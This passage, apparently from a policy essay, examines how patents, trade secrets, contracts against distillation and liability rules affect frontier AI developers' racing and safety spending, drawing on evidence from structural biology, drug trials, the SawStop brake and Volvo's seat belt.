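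It is also unclear whether a court would hold OpenAI to the pledge. *OpenAI's patent pledge*, a journal article, draws on *Moderna v Pfizer/BioNTech*, in which the UK High Court became the first court to analyse whether such pledges are enforceable. The pledge also covers only patents. Shubha Ghosh, quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI's Recent Patent Pledge*, notes that OpenAI can still enforce its copyrights, trade secrets and contracts, which protect far more of its business.

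Larger companies have deterred lawsuits from one another through defensive patenting. *Who owns artificial intelligence?* (Calvin and Leung, 2020) quotes Suzanne Michel, a Google patent lawyer, who in 2013 called this "mutually assured destruction". Google has an American patent on the transformer, the network design behind almost all of today's large language models. Its researchers published the design in 2017 and rivals built businesses on it, but Google is not known to have sued any of them over the patent.

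A developer with eight patents can't threaten much of a countersuit, but it could buy a portfolio if it needed one. Hall, Helmers and colleagues, in *The Choice between Formal and Informal Intellectual Property*, calculate that the buyers of Nortel's patents in 2011 paid about $750,000 per patent. At that price a thousand patents would cost $750 million, which is well within reach of a company that builds data centres.

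### What the developers keep to themselves

Leading AI developers have become more secretive since 2020, when Calvin and Leung described companies that patented heavily yet shared most of their research. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it left the model's size, training data and training method out of its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4. When it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning from users and listed competitive advantage among the factors it weighed. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay strategically important papers on generative AI by six months.

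DeepSeek releases its trained models for anyone to download, with reports that explain much of how it made them. Calvin and Leung describe how openness helps a company commercially by attracting researchers, building its reputation and bringing in customers for paid services. On balance, a company that is behind gains the most from openness, because it has fewer secrets to lose than a leader does. Neither kind of company seems to base its decision to publish on what it could patent.

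Departing employees take secrets with them, however. NCSES's *Companies with intellectual property protection methods, by industry* finds that 13.9% of American companies used nondisclosure or noncompete agreements in 2021, while 7.3% used trade secrets and 1.6% had utility patents. California, home to most of the American frontier developers, does not enforce noncompete agreements, so an engineer can resign from one developer and start at its rival the following week.

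The resulting disputes are about trade secrets. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to obtain confidential information. A federal judge dismissed the original complaint in February 2026 but let xAI amend it. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI supercomputers while he was setting up a business in China.

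Such cases punish people who take documents, but they do little to stop engineers from using what they know, since the law lets employees carry their general skill to the next job. So a developer's methods tend to spread to its nearest rivals within months, with or without a patent system, and the race models predict that firms race hardest when they are closely matched.

### Who owns what a model produces

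Under the standard terms of service, a developer usually doesn't own what its invention machine invents, although the two-stage race described earlier assumed that it might. Since 2023, OpenAI's terms have given customers ownership of the output and assigned them OpenAI's rights in it, "if any". Anthropic's commercial terms also give outputs to the customer, and under Google's terms for its Gemini models, Google will not claim ownership of generated content.

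The words "if any" matter because a contract can transfer only rights that already exist. Whether a drug company can patent a molecule it receives from a model therefore still depends on the inventorship rule.

For a developer that mostly sells access to its models, patents on AI-generated inventions would therefore affect the prize indirectly. If customers can patent what a model finds, the model is worth more to them and the developer can charge more for it, by an amount that depends on competition. The developer could capture much of the gain if no other model could find good molecules, but little if it had three equal rivals.

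Developers have shown interest in a direct share of the value their AI helps create. In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that as AI moves into fields such as drug discovery, licensing, agreements based on intellectual property and pricing tied to results would provide a share of the value created. OpenAI's standard terms contain no such claim, so it would have to negotiate one with each partner. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has gone further by setting up its own drug design company, Isomorphic Labs. In January 2024 Isomorphic signed deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis that are together worth up to nearly $3 billion if the research succeeds. Such payments depend heavily on the final drug having a patent.

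Google DeepMind and Isomorphic developed AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules. The terms of the free AlphaFold server forbid commercial use and the training of similar models on its results. Celera put similar restrictions on its gene data, and those restrictions held back later research more than patents did.

### Copying a model through its answers

A company can train a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Frontier developers complain about this form of copying most because it gives a follower some of the leader's ability without the leader's research costs.

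AI developers rely mainly on contracts to keep rivals from training on their models' output. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using output to develop models that compete with its own. Anthropic's terms forbid using its services to train competing models, and Google's terms for developers have a similar clause. Meta used to restrict training on the output of its Llama models, which anyone can download. It relaxed the rule in 2024, on condition that the new model have "Llama" in its name.

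In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in February 2026, saying that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy ordinary user might also reach, so this kind of copying is hard to spot.

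The law gives developers little protection beyond the contract. The customer owns the output, and in the United States nobody has copyright in text that an AI system wrote alone. Answers sold to the public are hard to claim as trade secrets, although a US appeals court held in 2020, in *Compulife v. Newman*, that using a bot to harvest an entire database through a public website can amount to taking a trade secret. A developer can sue for breach of contract only those who agreed to the terms, and collecting damages from a foreign company that signed up under false names is especially hard.

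Patents on AI-generated inventions would not fill this gap. A follower that distils a model copies its general ability from millions of answers, none of which need contain an invention. How well developers can detect distillation and whether courts enforce the contracts would affect how far followers lag behind the leader, and would probably affect the value of a lead more than any change to the inventorship rule.

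### Reading the patent counts

The number of AI patents is growing even though the frontier developers file few of them. IFI CLAIMS's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026) reports 107,279 grants worldwide in 2025, up 83% in three years, while American AI grants have fallen by about 7% since 2023. There were 209,518 applications worldwide. Nvidia filed the most applications on AI agents, with 225, followed by Google with 222 and Microsoft with 217.

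WIPO counts patent families, which group the filings made in different countries for the same invention. Families on generative AI doubled from 18,862 in 2024 to 37,808 in 2025. Inventors in China accounted for more than 43,000 over the two years, roughly three-quarters of the total. In 2025, inventors in the United States accounted for about 4,380 and those in Japan for 3,835.

Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) suggests that patent filings indicate where companies are directing their research. This is true of Nvidia and Google but not of the other frontier developers, and a ranking by filings would put Samsung far ahead of OpenAI. Most of Japan's total comes from SoftBank, which became the world's largest owner of generative AI patents with 2,985 families, nearly all filed in 2023 and published in 2025. SoftBank is a telecoms and investment group whose main connection to frontier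 AI is its investment in OpenAI.

The totals also depend on definitions. WIPO counts more than 435,000 AI patent families published in 2025, twice the number of applications that IFI CLAIMS reports for the year. And because of the 18-month publication delay, a count made in July 2026 either misses many applications filed in 2025 or goes by publication date.

Comparing countries is even harder. Calvin and Leung warned that most Chinese technology patents were utility models, which give weaker rights and get a lighter examination, and that the government paid researchers to file regardless of merit. Owners let 61% of those utility models and 37% of China's full invention patents lapse early, compared with 15% of American patents. China's patent office has since told local governments to end the subsidies. Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso (2026), in *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting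 Activity*, find that universities and public bodies still played a large part in China's AI patenting up to 2019, while companies dominated in the United States.

AI patent counts are of limited use for studying AI-generated inventions because they cover inventions about AI, whoever made them, and leave out inventions made by AI in other fields. A drug designed by a model is counted as a drug. WIPO's nearest category, generative AI for molecules, genes and proteins, had 766 patent families in 2025, and those mostly protect the tools. The counts also don't measure use. The National Science Board cites an analysis of patents linked to US small-business and defence research in which only 21.5% showed evidence of reaching the market.

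### Why a patent on a training method is hard to use

If a developer patented a better way to train models, infringement would be hard to detect. A rival infringes a patent on a method by carrying out its steps, which it would do inside its own data centre. Training produces a file of billions of numbers, and outsiders can rarely work out from it how the model was trained. If the rival sells only access to the model, they don't even see the file. If the model can be downloaded, they can see the network's design, but not the training process unless the rival describes it.

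In American courts, a patent owner must set out facts that make infringement plausible before it can demand a rival's internal records, but those facts are in the records. Evidence sometimes comes out through former employees, research papers or documents from other lawsuits, but this depends on luck and is less likely when a company says little in public.

A patent on a training method is harder to enforce when the training happens abroad. US law treats importing a product made by a patented process as infringement, but in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) the Federal Circuit limited this to physical goods and excluded information. No court seems to have decided whether a trained model counts as information. If it does, a developer could train a model with a US-patented method in a country where the method isn't patented, then sell the model in the United States.

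A developer that keeps a method secret also runs less risk than it once did. Before 2011, a rival who later patented the same method might have stopped the developer from using it. The America Invents Act of 2011 gives a defence against infringement claims to a company that used the method commercially in the United States for at least a year before the rival filed.

Such a patent would barely slow the two-firm race. In the earlier illustration, the loser always collected a licence fee of a tenth of the prize from the winner, which cut each firm's success rate from 3.37 to 2.71. If the loser instead has a 20% chance of finding enough evidence to sue and a 50% chance of then winning, it can expect only 1% of the prize on average, and each firm's success rate is 3.30. These probabilities are invented, and 20% may well be too high.

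The choice between granting and denying patents may hardly matter for the methods that improve frontier models. Developers keep these methods secret under today's rules, and would have good reason to keep doing so under any of the four options open to lawmakers.

### Where the rules would matter

The rules matter much more for products that companies sell openly, because competitors can study those products and patent owners can check competing products for infringement.

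Patents on AI-generated inventions would matter most for drugs, for the same reasons that drugs were the exception in the surveys. A developer like Alphabet, which owns a drug company, would gain directly from secure patents on AI-generated molecules.

Competitors can often analyse a new alloy or battery material and copy its composition, which makes a patent worth having. Sometimes, though, the hard part is making the material, and a firm can keep its manufacturing process secret, much as an AI developer keeps the details of its training runs secret.

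Patents on AI-designed chips could affect the frontier race by influencing who gets computing power. Nvidia already files heavily, and IFI CLAIMS counted 401 US AI patent applications from the company in 2025.

Some software belongs here too, because anyone who uses a product can see how its interface works or what an AI agent can do in it. Patents on such features could hurt smaller companies that build on frontier models, but a frontier developer that has to remove a feature still has its model.

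### Three scenarios from 2020

Calvin and Leung, then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, described three ways that intellectual property in AI might develop. They offered these scenarios as illustrations and gave no probabilities.

1. Open research continues. Companies hold patents as a deterrent, nobody attacks, and competition for talented researchers keeps them publishing.
2. Patent lawsuits and secrecy. One large company or a patent assertion entity starts suing, others retaliate, and developers stop publishing because their own papers could serve as evidence against them.
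3. Patent pools. Developers pool their patents, perhaps with ethical conditions such as a refusal to license makers of autonomous weapons.

The leading American developers have come closest to the second scenario. They have become secretive, but not because of a wave of patent suits. The patent truce of the first scenario has held, and Calvin and Leung expected recruitment to keep research open as long as companies did not sue each other. The commercial value of a lead seems to have outweighed the pressure from recruitment. Calvin and Leung's paper did not cover trade secrets, because information about them was too hard to get. Open research still continues at DeepSeek and other developers of downloadable models.

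No patent pool of the third kind has appeared among frontier developers. OpenAI's pledge comes closest, but it binds only one company, and loosely. Calvin and Leung's idea of using a pool to enforce ethical standards also depends on members owning patents that outsiders need. Anthropic and OpenAI, with eight and 35 applications respectively, would have little to contribute, and nobody has patented the methods outsiders want most.

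### Would stronger American patents help against China?

American patent advocates often argue that stronger patent rights would bring more investment in AI and so help the United States progress faster than China. Quinn (2026), for example, argues in *The AI Arms Race Runs Through the Patent System* that the United States can't treat patent policy as an afterthought if it wants to lead in AI.

The United States gives patents to foreigners on the same terms as to Americans, as international trade rules require. Chinese companies received 30,913 American patents in 2025 and Japanese companies 42,971, according to Quartz's *U.S. patent grants were down in 2025 after a record 2024*. Samsung, a South Korean company, filed the most AI applications in the United States that year. Stronger American patents therefore raise the reward for anyone who sells in the American market, including foreign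 companies.

American companies do sell more in the United States, so the argument has some merit. Suppose that stronger patents add 10% to the profits a developer makes there. An American developer that earns 60% of its profits in the United States gains 6%, while a Chinese developer that earns 5% there gains 0.5%, so the gap widens slightly in America's favour. But every American developer gets the same 6%, so the prize in their race against each other grows too. In the two-firm example, raising the prize from 10 to 10.6 raises each firm's success rate from 3.37 to 3.57. If developers already move too fast for safety, this is a drawback of the policy, and it mainly affects the race among American companies.

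American patents also have no force in China, and few owners file in both countries. WIPO finds that only about 9% of the generative AI patent families published in 2025 covered more than one jurisdiction. Companies in each country can therefore use, at home, most of the inventions patented only in the other. Because Chinese inventors file many more patents, Americans may have more to gain from reading Chinese patents than the reverse. The American government can issue secrecy orders that forbid publication of the most sensitive inventions. According to the National Science Board, about 6,500 were in force at the end of the 2024 fiscal year.

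Patents are better at keeping out foreign goods than foreign AI models. The US International Trade Commission can block imports that infringe US patents, so it might block a Chinese chip. But in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), the Federal Circuit held that this power doesn't extend to data sent electronically, so it would not stop anyone from downloading a Chinese model.

The evidence so far gives little support to the argument. According to ARY News' *China tops AI patents, publications in new Stanford report*, Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that China leads in the number of AI patents and the United States leads in top models and patent impact. Calvin and Leung had already noted that AI investment boomed while it was unclear what could be patented. American developers built their lead in those years, mostly without filing for patents.

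The case is stronger for drugs, where exclusivity does attract investment, and perhaps for chips. In those industries, it supports good patents in general, and a company from Shanghai or Basel that files in the United States would benefit as much as one from Boston.

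## What evidence links exclusive rights to spending on safety

Exclusive rights could raise or lower safety spending. They bring in money that a developer can spend on safety, but they also raise the reward for finishing first, which is a reason to skimp. Nobody has measured either effect among AI developers. The closest evidence is about patented safety inventions and about scientists and drug companies, whose work outsiders can check for carefulness.

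### Who benefits from safety

Some safety work improves the product for its buyers. A bank that uses an AI model to process payments will pay more for one that rarely makes up account numbers. Exclusive rights can reward this kind of safety, called reliability here, as they reward any other improvement. A developer with a patented or secret method that halves errors can charge more until its rivals catch up.

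Other safety work protects people who never bought the product, for instance by stopping a model from helping someone build a biological weapon. Customers pay little for catastrophe prevention because each gets a tiny share of the benefit and cannot see whether it worked. A patent lets its owner charge for an invention, but only as much as buyers will pay.

Suppose a precaution costs $100 million and lowers the chance of a $50 trillion catastrophe by one in 100,000. The precaution is worth $500 million to the world. A developer worth $1 trillion, which would lose everything in the catastrophe, gains only $10 million from the precaution, so it won't pay for it. If exclusive rights raised the developer's value by a fifth, it would have more to lose, and its gain would rise to $12 million, which is still far less than the $100 million cost.

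Work that reduces risk sometimes also makes a product more appealing. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research, and it also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. In such cases, exclusive rights could incidentally lead developers to fund catastrophe prevention, but only up to the level that customers notice.

### Racing and care in structural biology

The best evidence that racing makes researchers less careful comes from structural biology, where scientists compete for credit for being first to work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that teams beaten to a discovery received 21% fewer citations.

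*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) examines how this competition affects the quality of the work. Structural biologists deposit their results in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data. Researchers cannot manipulate the scores, which measure how carefully a team worked, separately from how important the protein is. The sample covers 20,434 proteins whose structures nobody had deposited before.

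The economists estimated each protein's potential by predicting its citations from facts known before the work began, such as the organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. They then compared high-potential proteins (the 90th percentile) with low-potential ones (the 10th). About 6% of low-potential proteins were in a race, meaning that two teams were working on the same structure at the same time, compared with about 10% of high-potential proteins. Teams finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, but the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move a typical structure from the middle of the quality range to about the bottom quarter.

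Important proteins might simply be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein tested that explanation in several ways.

| Comparison | Time taken | Quality, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| High-potential against low-potential proteins | 2.4 months shorter | 0.7 lower |
| The same, allowing for the protein's size | 2.3 months shorter | 0.6 lower |
| The same, measured against groups that care less about being first | 4.3 months shorter | 0.4 lower |
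| Human proteins against those of other species | About 2 months shorter | 0.2 lower |

Protein size strongly predicts quality, because large proteins are hard to crystallise and model, but controlling for size barely changes the result. The third comparison uses publicly funded structural genomics groups, which aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They write papers about only a fifth of their structures, so being scooped matters little to them. If difficulty explained the pattern, the quality of their structures should fall as steeply as that of other groups as proteins become more important, but it falls much less. Hill and Stein consider the 0.4 a conservative estimate, since these groups may also care somewhat about priority.

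The last comparison assumes that human proteins attract more competition because of their medical uses but are no harder to solve. The human proteins in the sample are, if anything, slightly simpler.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Some read that a rival team was almost certainly working on the same project, and others that almost certainly nobody was. The first group expected to finish in 11 months and the second in 17. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of six and 5% to 10% lower on repeating key experiments and running extra ones. Researchers in nine other fields gave broadly similar answers. The answers are stated intentions, and fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted replied, but the scenarios were randomly assigned and the results agree with the database.

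In Hill and Stein's model, a more valuable project makes scientists less careful by drawing in rivals. The larger reward does not lower care by itself, because careless work loses the same fraction of a large reward as of a small one. Entering frontier AI costs billions of dollars, so the larger rewards that patents offer may attract few new developers, and would then do little to reduce care in this way. But exclusive rights also widen the gap between the rewards for first and second place, and in the model a wider gap makes scientists hurry more.

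The quality of scientific work is more like reliability than catastrophe prevention. Scientists hurry even though they lose some of the credit for poor work, and an AI developer that bears only a fraction of the harm it risks has even less reason to slow down.

Other teams could also repair the damage, and their later work recovered most of the lost quality, though redoing the structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI catastrophe might leave nobody able to redo the work.

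### What drug companies hide when a rival appears

Drug companies race one another too, and American law requires them to post the results of most clinical trials within a year of finishing. *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition* (Kao, 2022) studies how this reporting changes when regulators approve a promising rival drug for the same disease. Companies cannot predict the exact date of an approval, so its timing is close to random. They were 13% less likely to report their own results after a rival's approval. Competition affected reporting more in privately sponsored trials than in publicly funded ones.

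Kao found little sign that the companies had begun testing worse drugs. They seem to have kept quiet to avoid helping competitors. They also delayed reports to protect patents they had yet to secure, because published results can count against a later application. The patent system therefore gave them a reason to withhold safety information. An AI developer that planned to patent a way of catching dangerous behaviour might likewise withhold its test results until it had filed.

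A later study differs from Kao on timing. According to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), some companies under competitive pressure rush to disclose before their rivals, but edit their research objectives after the trials end. Clinical Insider's *Competition shapes how sponsors comply with trial disclosure rules* (2025) reports that competition leads companies to change their stated objectives more extensively. The studies agree that competition makes the public record less trustworthy, either because results are missing or because companies rewrite their objectives to fit the results.

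Pressure can also lead to poor decisions without a race. In ACRP's *Negative Shocks May Hit Twice in Pharmaceutical Development* (2020), Manuel Hermosilla reports that companies roughly double their licensing of other firms' drugs in the year after one of their own fails in its final trials. The drugs they license in that rush are about 10% less likely to reach the market. Badly written contracts may explain part of this.

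### When the prize depends on proof of safety

The drug industry provides the best example of exclusive rights leading companies to spend on safety. Trials in people involve thousands of patients and typically last five to ten years, and about 90% of the drugs that enter them are never approved. Companies pay for these trials because an approved drug with exclusive rights earns a lot, and the study of new uses for old drugs found that they largely stop paying for them once those rights expire.

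*Rethinking Pharmaceutical Innovation Policy*, from INET, an institute that funds economic research, divides the knowledge behind a new drug into the compound and the evidence that it is safe and works in people. The evidence drives the economics of the industry. On this view, exclusivity funds safety evidence as much as inventions.

A vaccine patent does not require evidence that the vaccine is safe, and companies usually file before they have it. Regulators require that evidence before they allow sales. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han and co-authors, 2021) contrasts this with AI, where the winner of a race can in most cases deploy its system without first showing that it is safe.

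In an invented example, two firms compete for a prize of 100, and each can be careful or fast. A fast firm finishes before a careful one 60% of the time, and two firms that make the same choice are equally likely to finish first. A careful firm's product passes a safety check 90% of the time, while a fast firm's passes 40% of the time if the check is strict and 80% if it is lax. If the first firm's product fails, the other firm may try. The table shows what a firm can expect to earn.

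| Check | Rival's choice | Earnings if careful | Earnings if fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Careful | 50 | 60 |
| None | Fast | 40 | 50 |
| Strict | Careful | 50 | 26 |
| Strict | Fast | 68 | 32 |
| Lax | Careful | 50 | 51 |
| Lax | Fast | 47 | 48 |

If nobody inspects an AI system before its owner can profit from it, a developer earns more by being fast than by being careful, whatever its rival does, but a strict inspection reverses this. Doubling the prize doubles every payoff, so a patent that makes the prize larger strengthens whichever incentive already exists. Whether stronger rights over AI-generated inventions would raise or lower safety spending may therefore depend mostly on whether there is such an inspection.

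Several studies of drug regulators suggest that safety checks weaken when reviewers hurry. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators around the world approve far more drugs in December than in other months. Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reported adverse effects, even compared with drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found a similar problem with approvals just before the US Food and Drug Administration's official deadlines, though other researchers dispute that result.

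The evidence on the FDA's fast track for breakthrough drugs is also mixed. Hanu Tyagi and Rachna Shah examined more than 300 drugs approved between 2012 and 2019, and the University of Illinois reports that those on the fast track averaged 1,722 more serious adverse events a year. There were about 875 fewer where the FDA required a company to run a safety plan after approval, while its strongest warning labels made no significant difference. Breakthrough drugs also go to very sick patients, and statistical adjustments may not fully account for this. *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (ITIF, 2025) argues that the programme shortened late-stage development by 23% while maintaining safety standards.

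A patent's term runs from filing, so longer testing leaves fewer years of exclusive sales, as the University of Akron notes in an account of Professor Lietzan's research. Congress restores part of the lost time. Market exclusivity that starts at approval does not penalize longer testing in this way.

### Whether any AI rule works this way

Developers can release a frontier model in the United States or the European Union without first proving that it is safe. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks or face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. These rules punish some failures after release, but they let developers start selling a model before a regulator has approved it.

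Since 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering many chatbots to the public. The assessment concentrates on political and other forbidden content, so it gives developers a strong reason to control what their models write and much less reason to prevent catastrophes. Many countries also require approval for AI-based medical devices, but regulators judge whether the device is safe for patients and don't inspect a frontier model inside it for other risks.

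A safety check before release would also leave some of the rewards from exclusive rights unaffected, because a developer could run a dangerous model privately and patent the drugs and materials it invents without ever selling access to the model. Patent offices do not assess whether the system that produced an invention was safe.

Lawmakers could allow patents on AI-generated inventions only when the system that made them had passed an independent safety audit. Customers usually own what a model produces, so a drug company would want a certified model, and customers would then be paying for catastrophe prevention. No country has tried this, and the obstacles are large. Applicants could leave out the AI's role, as they can now. International trade rules limit the conditions a country may attach to patents, and the rule would not cover inventions that a developer keeps secret. The rule would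 work best for drugs, because regulators already see a company's records and could ask which systems it used.

### A table saw and a seat belt

Rights over a safety invention affect who adopts it as well as who pays for it. Two famous devices illustrate this, one whose owner kept control of the rights and one whose owner gave them up.

In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, invented a brake for table saws. The blade carries a small electrical signal that changes when skin touches it, and the brake then stops the blade within a few thousandths of a second. Roughly 30,000 Americans a year go to emergency rooms with table saw injuries. Gass patented the brake and offered to license it to the large toolmakers, reportedly for 3% of the wholesale price, rising to 8% if most of the industry signed up. None took a licence. Gass and his partners founded SawStop and began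 selling saws in 2004.

SawStop then used its patents against Bosch, which had introduced a saw that pulled the blade out of reach in a different way. In 2017 the US International Trade Commission barred imports of the Bosch saw for infringement. Gass had asked the federal product safety regulator in 2003 to require such protection, and toolmakers objected that a rule would give SawStop a monopoly. In 2024 SawStop offered to give up an important patent once a rule took effect, but more than twenty years after the petition the regulator had still not adopted a rule.

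The patents gave Gass a reason to develop the brake, and they protected a small company that brought it to market when the established firms would not. But they also kept the brake out of most saws and gave opponents of regulation an argument. The brake also adds a good deal to the price of a cheap saw, so it might have spread slowly even without patents.

Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin, in 1959. It patented the belt and let other carmakers use it free of charge, but this did not make the belt universal. The United States required seat belts in new cars from 1968, yet in the early 1980s only about one American driver in seven wore one. Use rose after states began requiring people to wear them, starting with New York in 1984, and passed 90% in the 2010s.

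Volvo removed an obstacle to the adoption of the three-point seat belt by letting other carmakers use its patent for free, but governments were responsible for most of the adoption that followed. Volvo's decision also made it easier for regulators to require the belt, because no single company controlled it.

Both devices protect their buyers, yet adoption was slow. Customers are even less likely to support a technique that mainly protects strangers, so a licence fee would slow its spread more. If lawmakers want every developer to use some method of monitoring models, the Volvo arrangement suits them better. Somebody still has to pay for inventing the method, but grants or prizes can do that without restricting its use.

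### Liability as another lever

The saw makers had another reason to act in 2010, when a jury awarded $1.5 million to Carlos Osorio, who had injured his hand on a Ryobi saw without the brake. SawStop's product helped show that a safer design was possible. Patents give the inventor of a safer device something to sell, while manufacturers that leave it out may have to pay damages for injuries.

In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that medical device patents fell significantly in American states that limited the damages patients could recover from doctors and hospitals. The drop was largest in the fields where patients sue most often. Doctors who face lawsuits apparently want equipment that makes mistakes less likely, and inventors respond to that demand.

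*Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021) examines what happened after news broke in 2009 that CT scanners had given patients far too much radiation. At one Los Angeles hospital, more than 200 people had received about eight times the normal dose. Patents and new products that reduce radiation risk then increased relative to those for comparable devices. The increase came more from public alarm than from any new legal duty, as companies redirected research towards safety once customers and regulators started to care about the danger. Patents did not cause the shift, but they probably helped companies profit from it.

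Liability can also stop useful work. Galasso and Luo studied a period when American suppliers of the plastics used in medical implants suddenly faced much greater legal risk. The suppliers earned little from implants and could have lost a great deal, so some withdrew, and innovation in implants fell sharply.

For AI, liability has an advantage over patents because it can make a developer account for harm to people who are not its customers. It works poorly for the largest harms, since a company cannot pay out more than it owns and a court may be unable to hear the case. Mandatory insurance or certification would cover more of the risk, because an insurer or certifier would have to check the developer before the harm occurred. Liability also leaves the reward for being first unchanged, so it would work alongside any patent rule.

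### What AI developers do with safety techniques

AI developers mostly publish their safety techniques. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found about 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The filing counts show that Anthropic and OpenAI have hardly any patents of any kind, so they are unlikely to hold many on safety. Google files widely and could own more, but it has also given some methods away. In 2024 it released the code for SynthID Text, which marks AI-written text so that software can recognise it.

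Publishing safety work helps developers with reputation and recruitment, as other open research does. They lose little by sharing it, since few customers choose a model for its catastrophe prevention. They also benefit when competitors are safer, because an accident at any company could bring harsh regulation on them all. Some details stay secret because a full description of a filter helps people get around it.

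A published technique can still be expensive to use. In early 2025 Anthropic described its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with weapons and other serious dangers. The version tested for everyday use needed 23.7% more computing power, though Anthropic has since made cheaper versions. Any rival could build something similar from the paper, but it would have to pay for the extra computing. For such methods, running costs hold back adoption more than patents do, so letting rivals copy them for free, as Volvo did with its seat belt, is not enough.

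Stronger patents would probably do little to increase safety research, since developers already give most of it away. Such patents might reduce it if companies began to delay safety papers until they had filed applications, as drug companies delay trial results.

### What developers spend

There are almost no figures on how much AI developers spend on safety. No accounting rule requires a company to report safety spending separately, and there is no agreed definition of it. A company may count both the staff who train a chatbot to refuse to write insults and the staff who test whether a model would deceive its operators as safety staff, although customers pay for much of the first kind of work and little of the second. Spending on computing power is even harder to classify, because a single training run can serve both safety and capability.

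In July 2023 OpenAI made the clearest public commitment to safety spending, promising to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It dissolved the responsible team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the team's co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned, writing that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". OpenAI's revenue was growing quickly at the time. One company's broken promise proves little, but it is a reason to doubt that extra income, from patents or anything else, would automatically go to safety.

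The share of AI papers that concern safety is a rough measure of safety research across the field. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues cited an estimate that this share was 1% to 3%, and asked companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety. The share is a poor measure of spending inside companies, because they publish only part of their work. The 5% of computing power allotted to safety in Gan's race model is an assumption. Without better figures, nobody could tell whether a change in patent law had raised or lowered a developer's safety spending, even years afterwards.

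### Licences with safety conditions

A patent owner can refuse a licence to anyone who won't accept its terms, so patents might help impose safety standards. In the patent pool that Calvin and Leung imagined, licences and membership could depend on a commitment to shared standards. They point to the patent pools of standard-setting bodies as a precedent.

A closer example is the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts that owns important patents on the gene-editing method CRISPR. When it licensed them to the seed company Monsanto in 2016, it forbade certain uses, including gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. Companies accepted such terms because they needed the patents. Some licences for downloadable AI models also ban harmful uses, but they rely on contract and copyright, and they restrict users without requiring anything of the developer.

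A patent pool can impose conditions only on developers who need its patents, and frontier developers mostly do not. Even if the pool could prove that one of them had used a patented method and broken the conditions, a very rich company might treat the payment as a cost of doing business. Smaller companies and developers of downloadable models would be easier to catch, so the conditions would most constrain the firms furthest from the frontier. A reckless developer in a country where the pool had no patents could ignore the conditions.

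A patent pool covering advanced chips would have more power, because every developer needs them and few companies make them. But American patent rights in a product end once the owner has authorised its sale. The pool could therefore set conditions for the company that makes a chip, but it would need contracts to bind the company that trains a model on it. Governments can already impose conditions on both companies through export controls and regulation.

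Antitrust law also limits cooperation on safety. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains that section 1 of America's Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. An agreement to pause development when a model proves dangerous might look like a restriction of output, which the Act was meant to prevent. Even uncertain liability deters companies. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems, and Felstead thinks they may have tested only released models because they feared regulators.

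In a patent pool with safety conditions, rivals would be agreeing to withhold licenses from some firms. Calvin and Leung warn that such joint refusals need caution. In the late 1990s the US Justice Department told the owners of patents on digital video and DVDs that it did not intend to challenge their pools, partly because the pools would license anyone on equal terms. A safety pool would be designed to turn some applicants away. Its members could argue that any company could meet the conditions, but outsiders might suspect that the largest developers had written standards that only they could afford to meet.

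Felstead suggests several ways to make cooperation safer for the companies:

- Congress could amend the law that protects joint research, which now excludes agreements to restrict output, to allow pauses tied to specific dangers and limited in time.
- It could exempt the sharing of AI safety information, as a 2015 law does for cybersecurity threats.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024.
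- Companies could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance.

None of these proposals requires patents. If the largest developers were willing to accept common safety standards, they could sign an agreement directly. A patent pool would add only the power to exclude outsiders who need its inventions, and developers unwilling to accept the standards would not put their patents in it.
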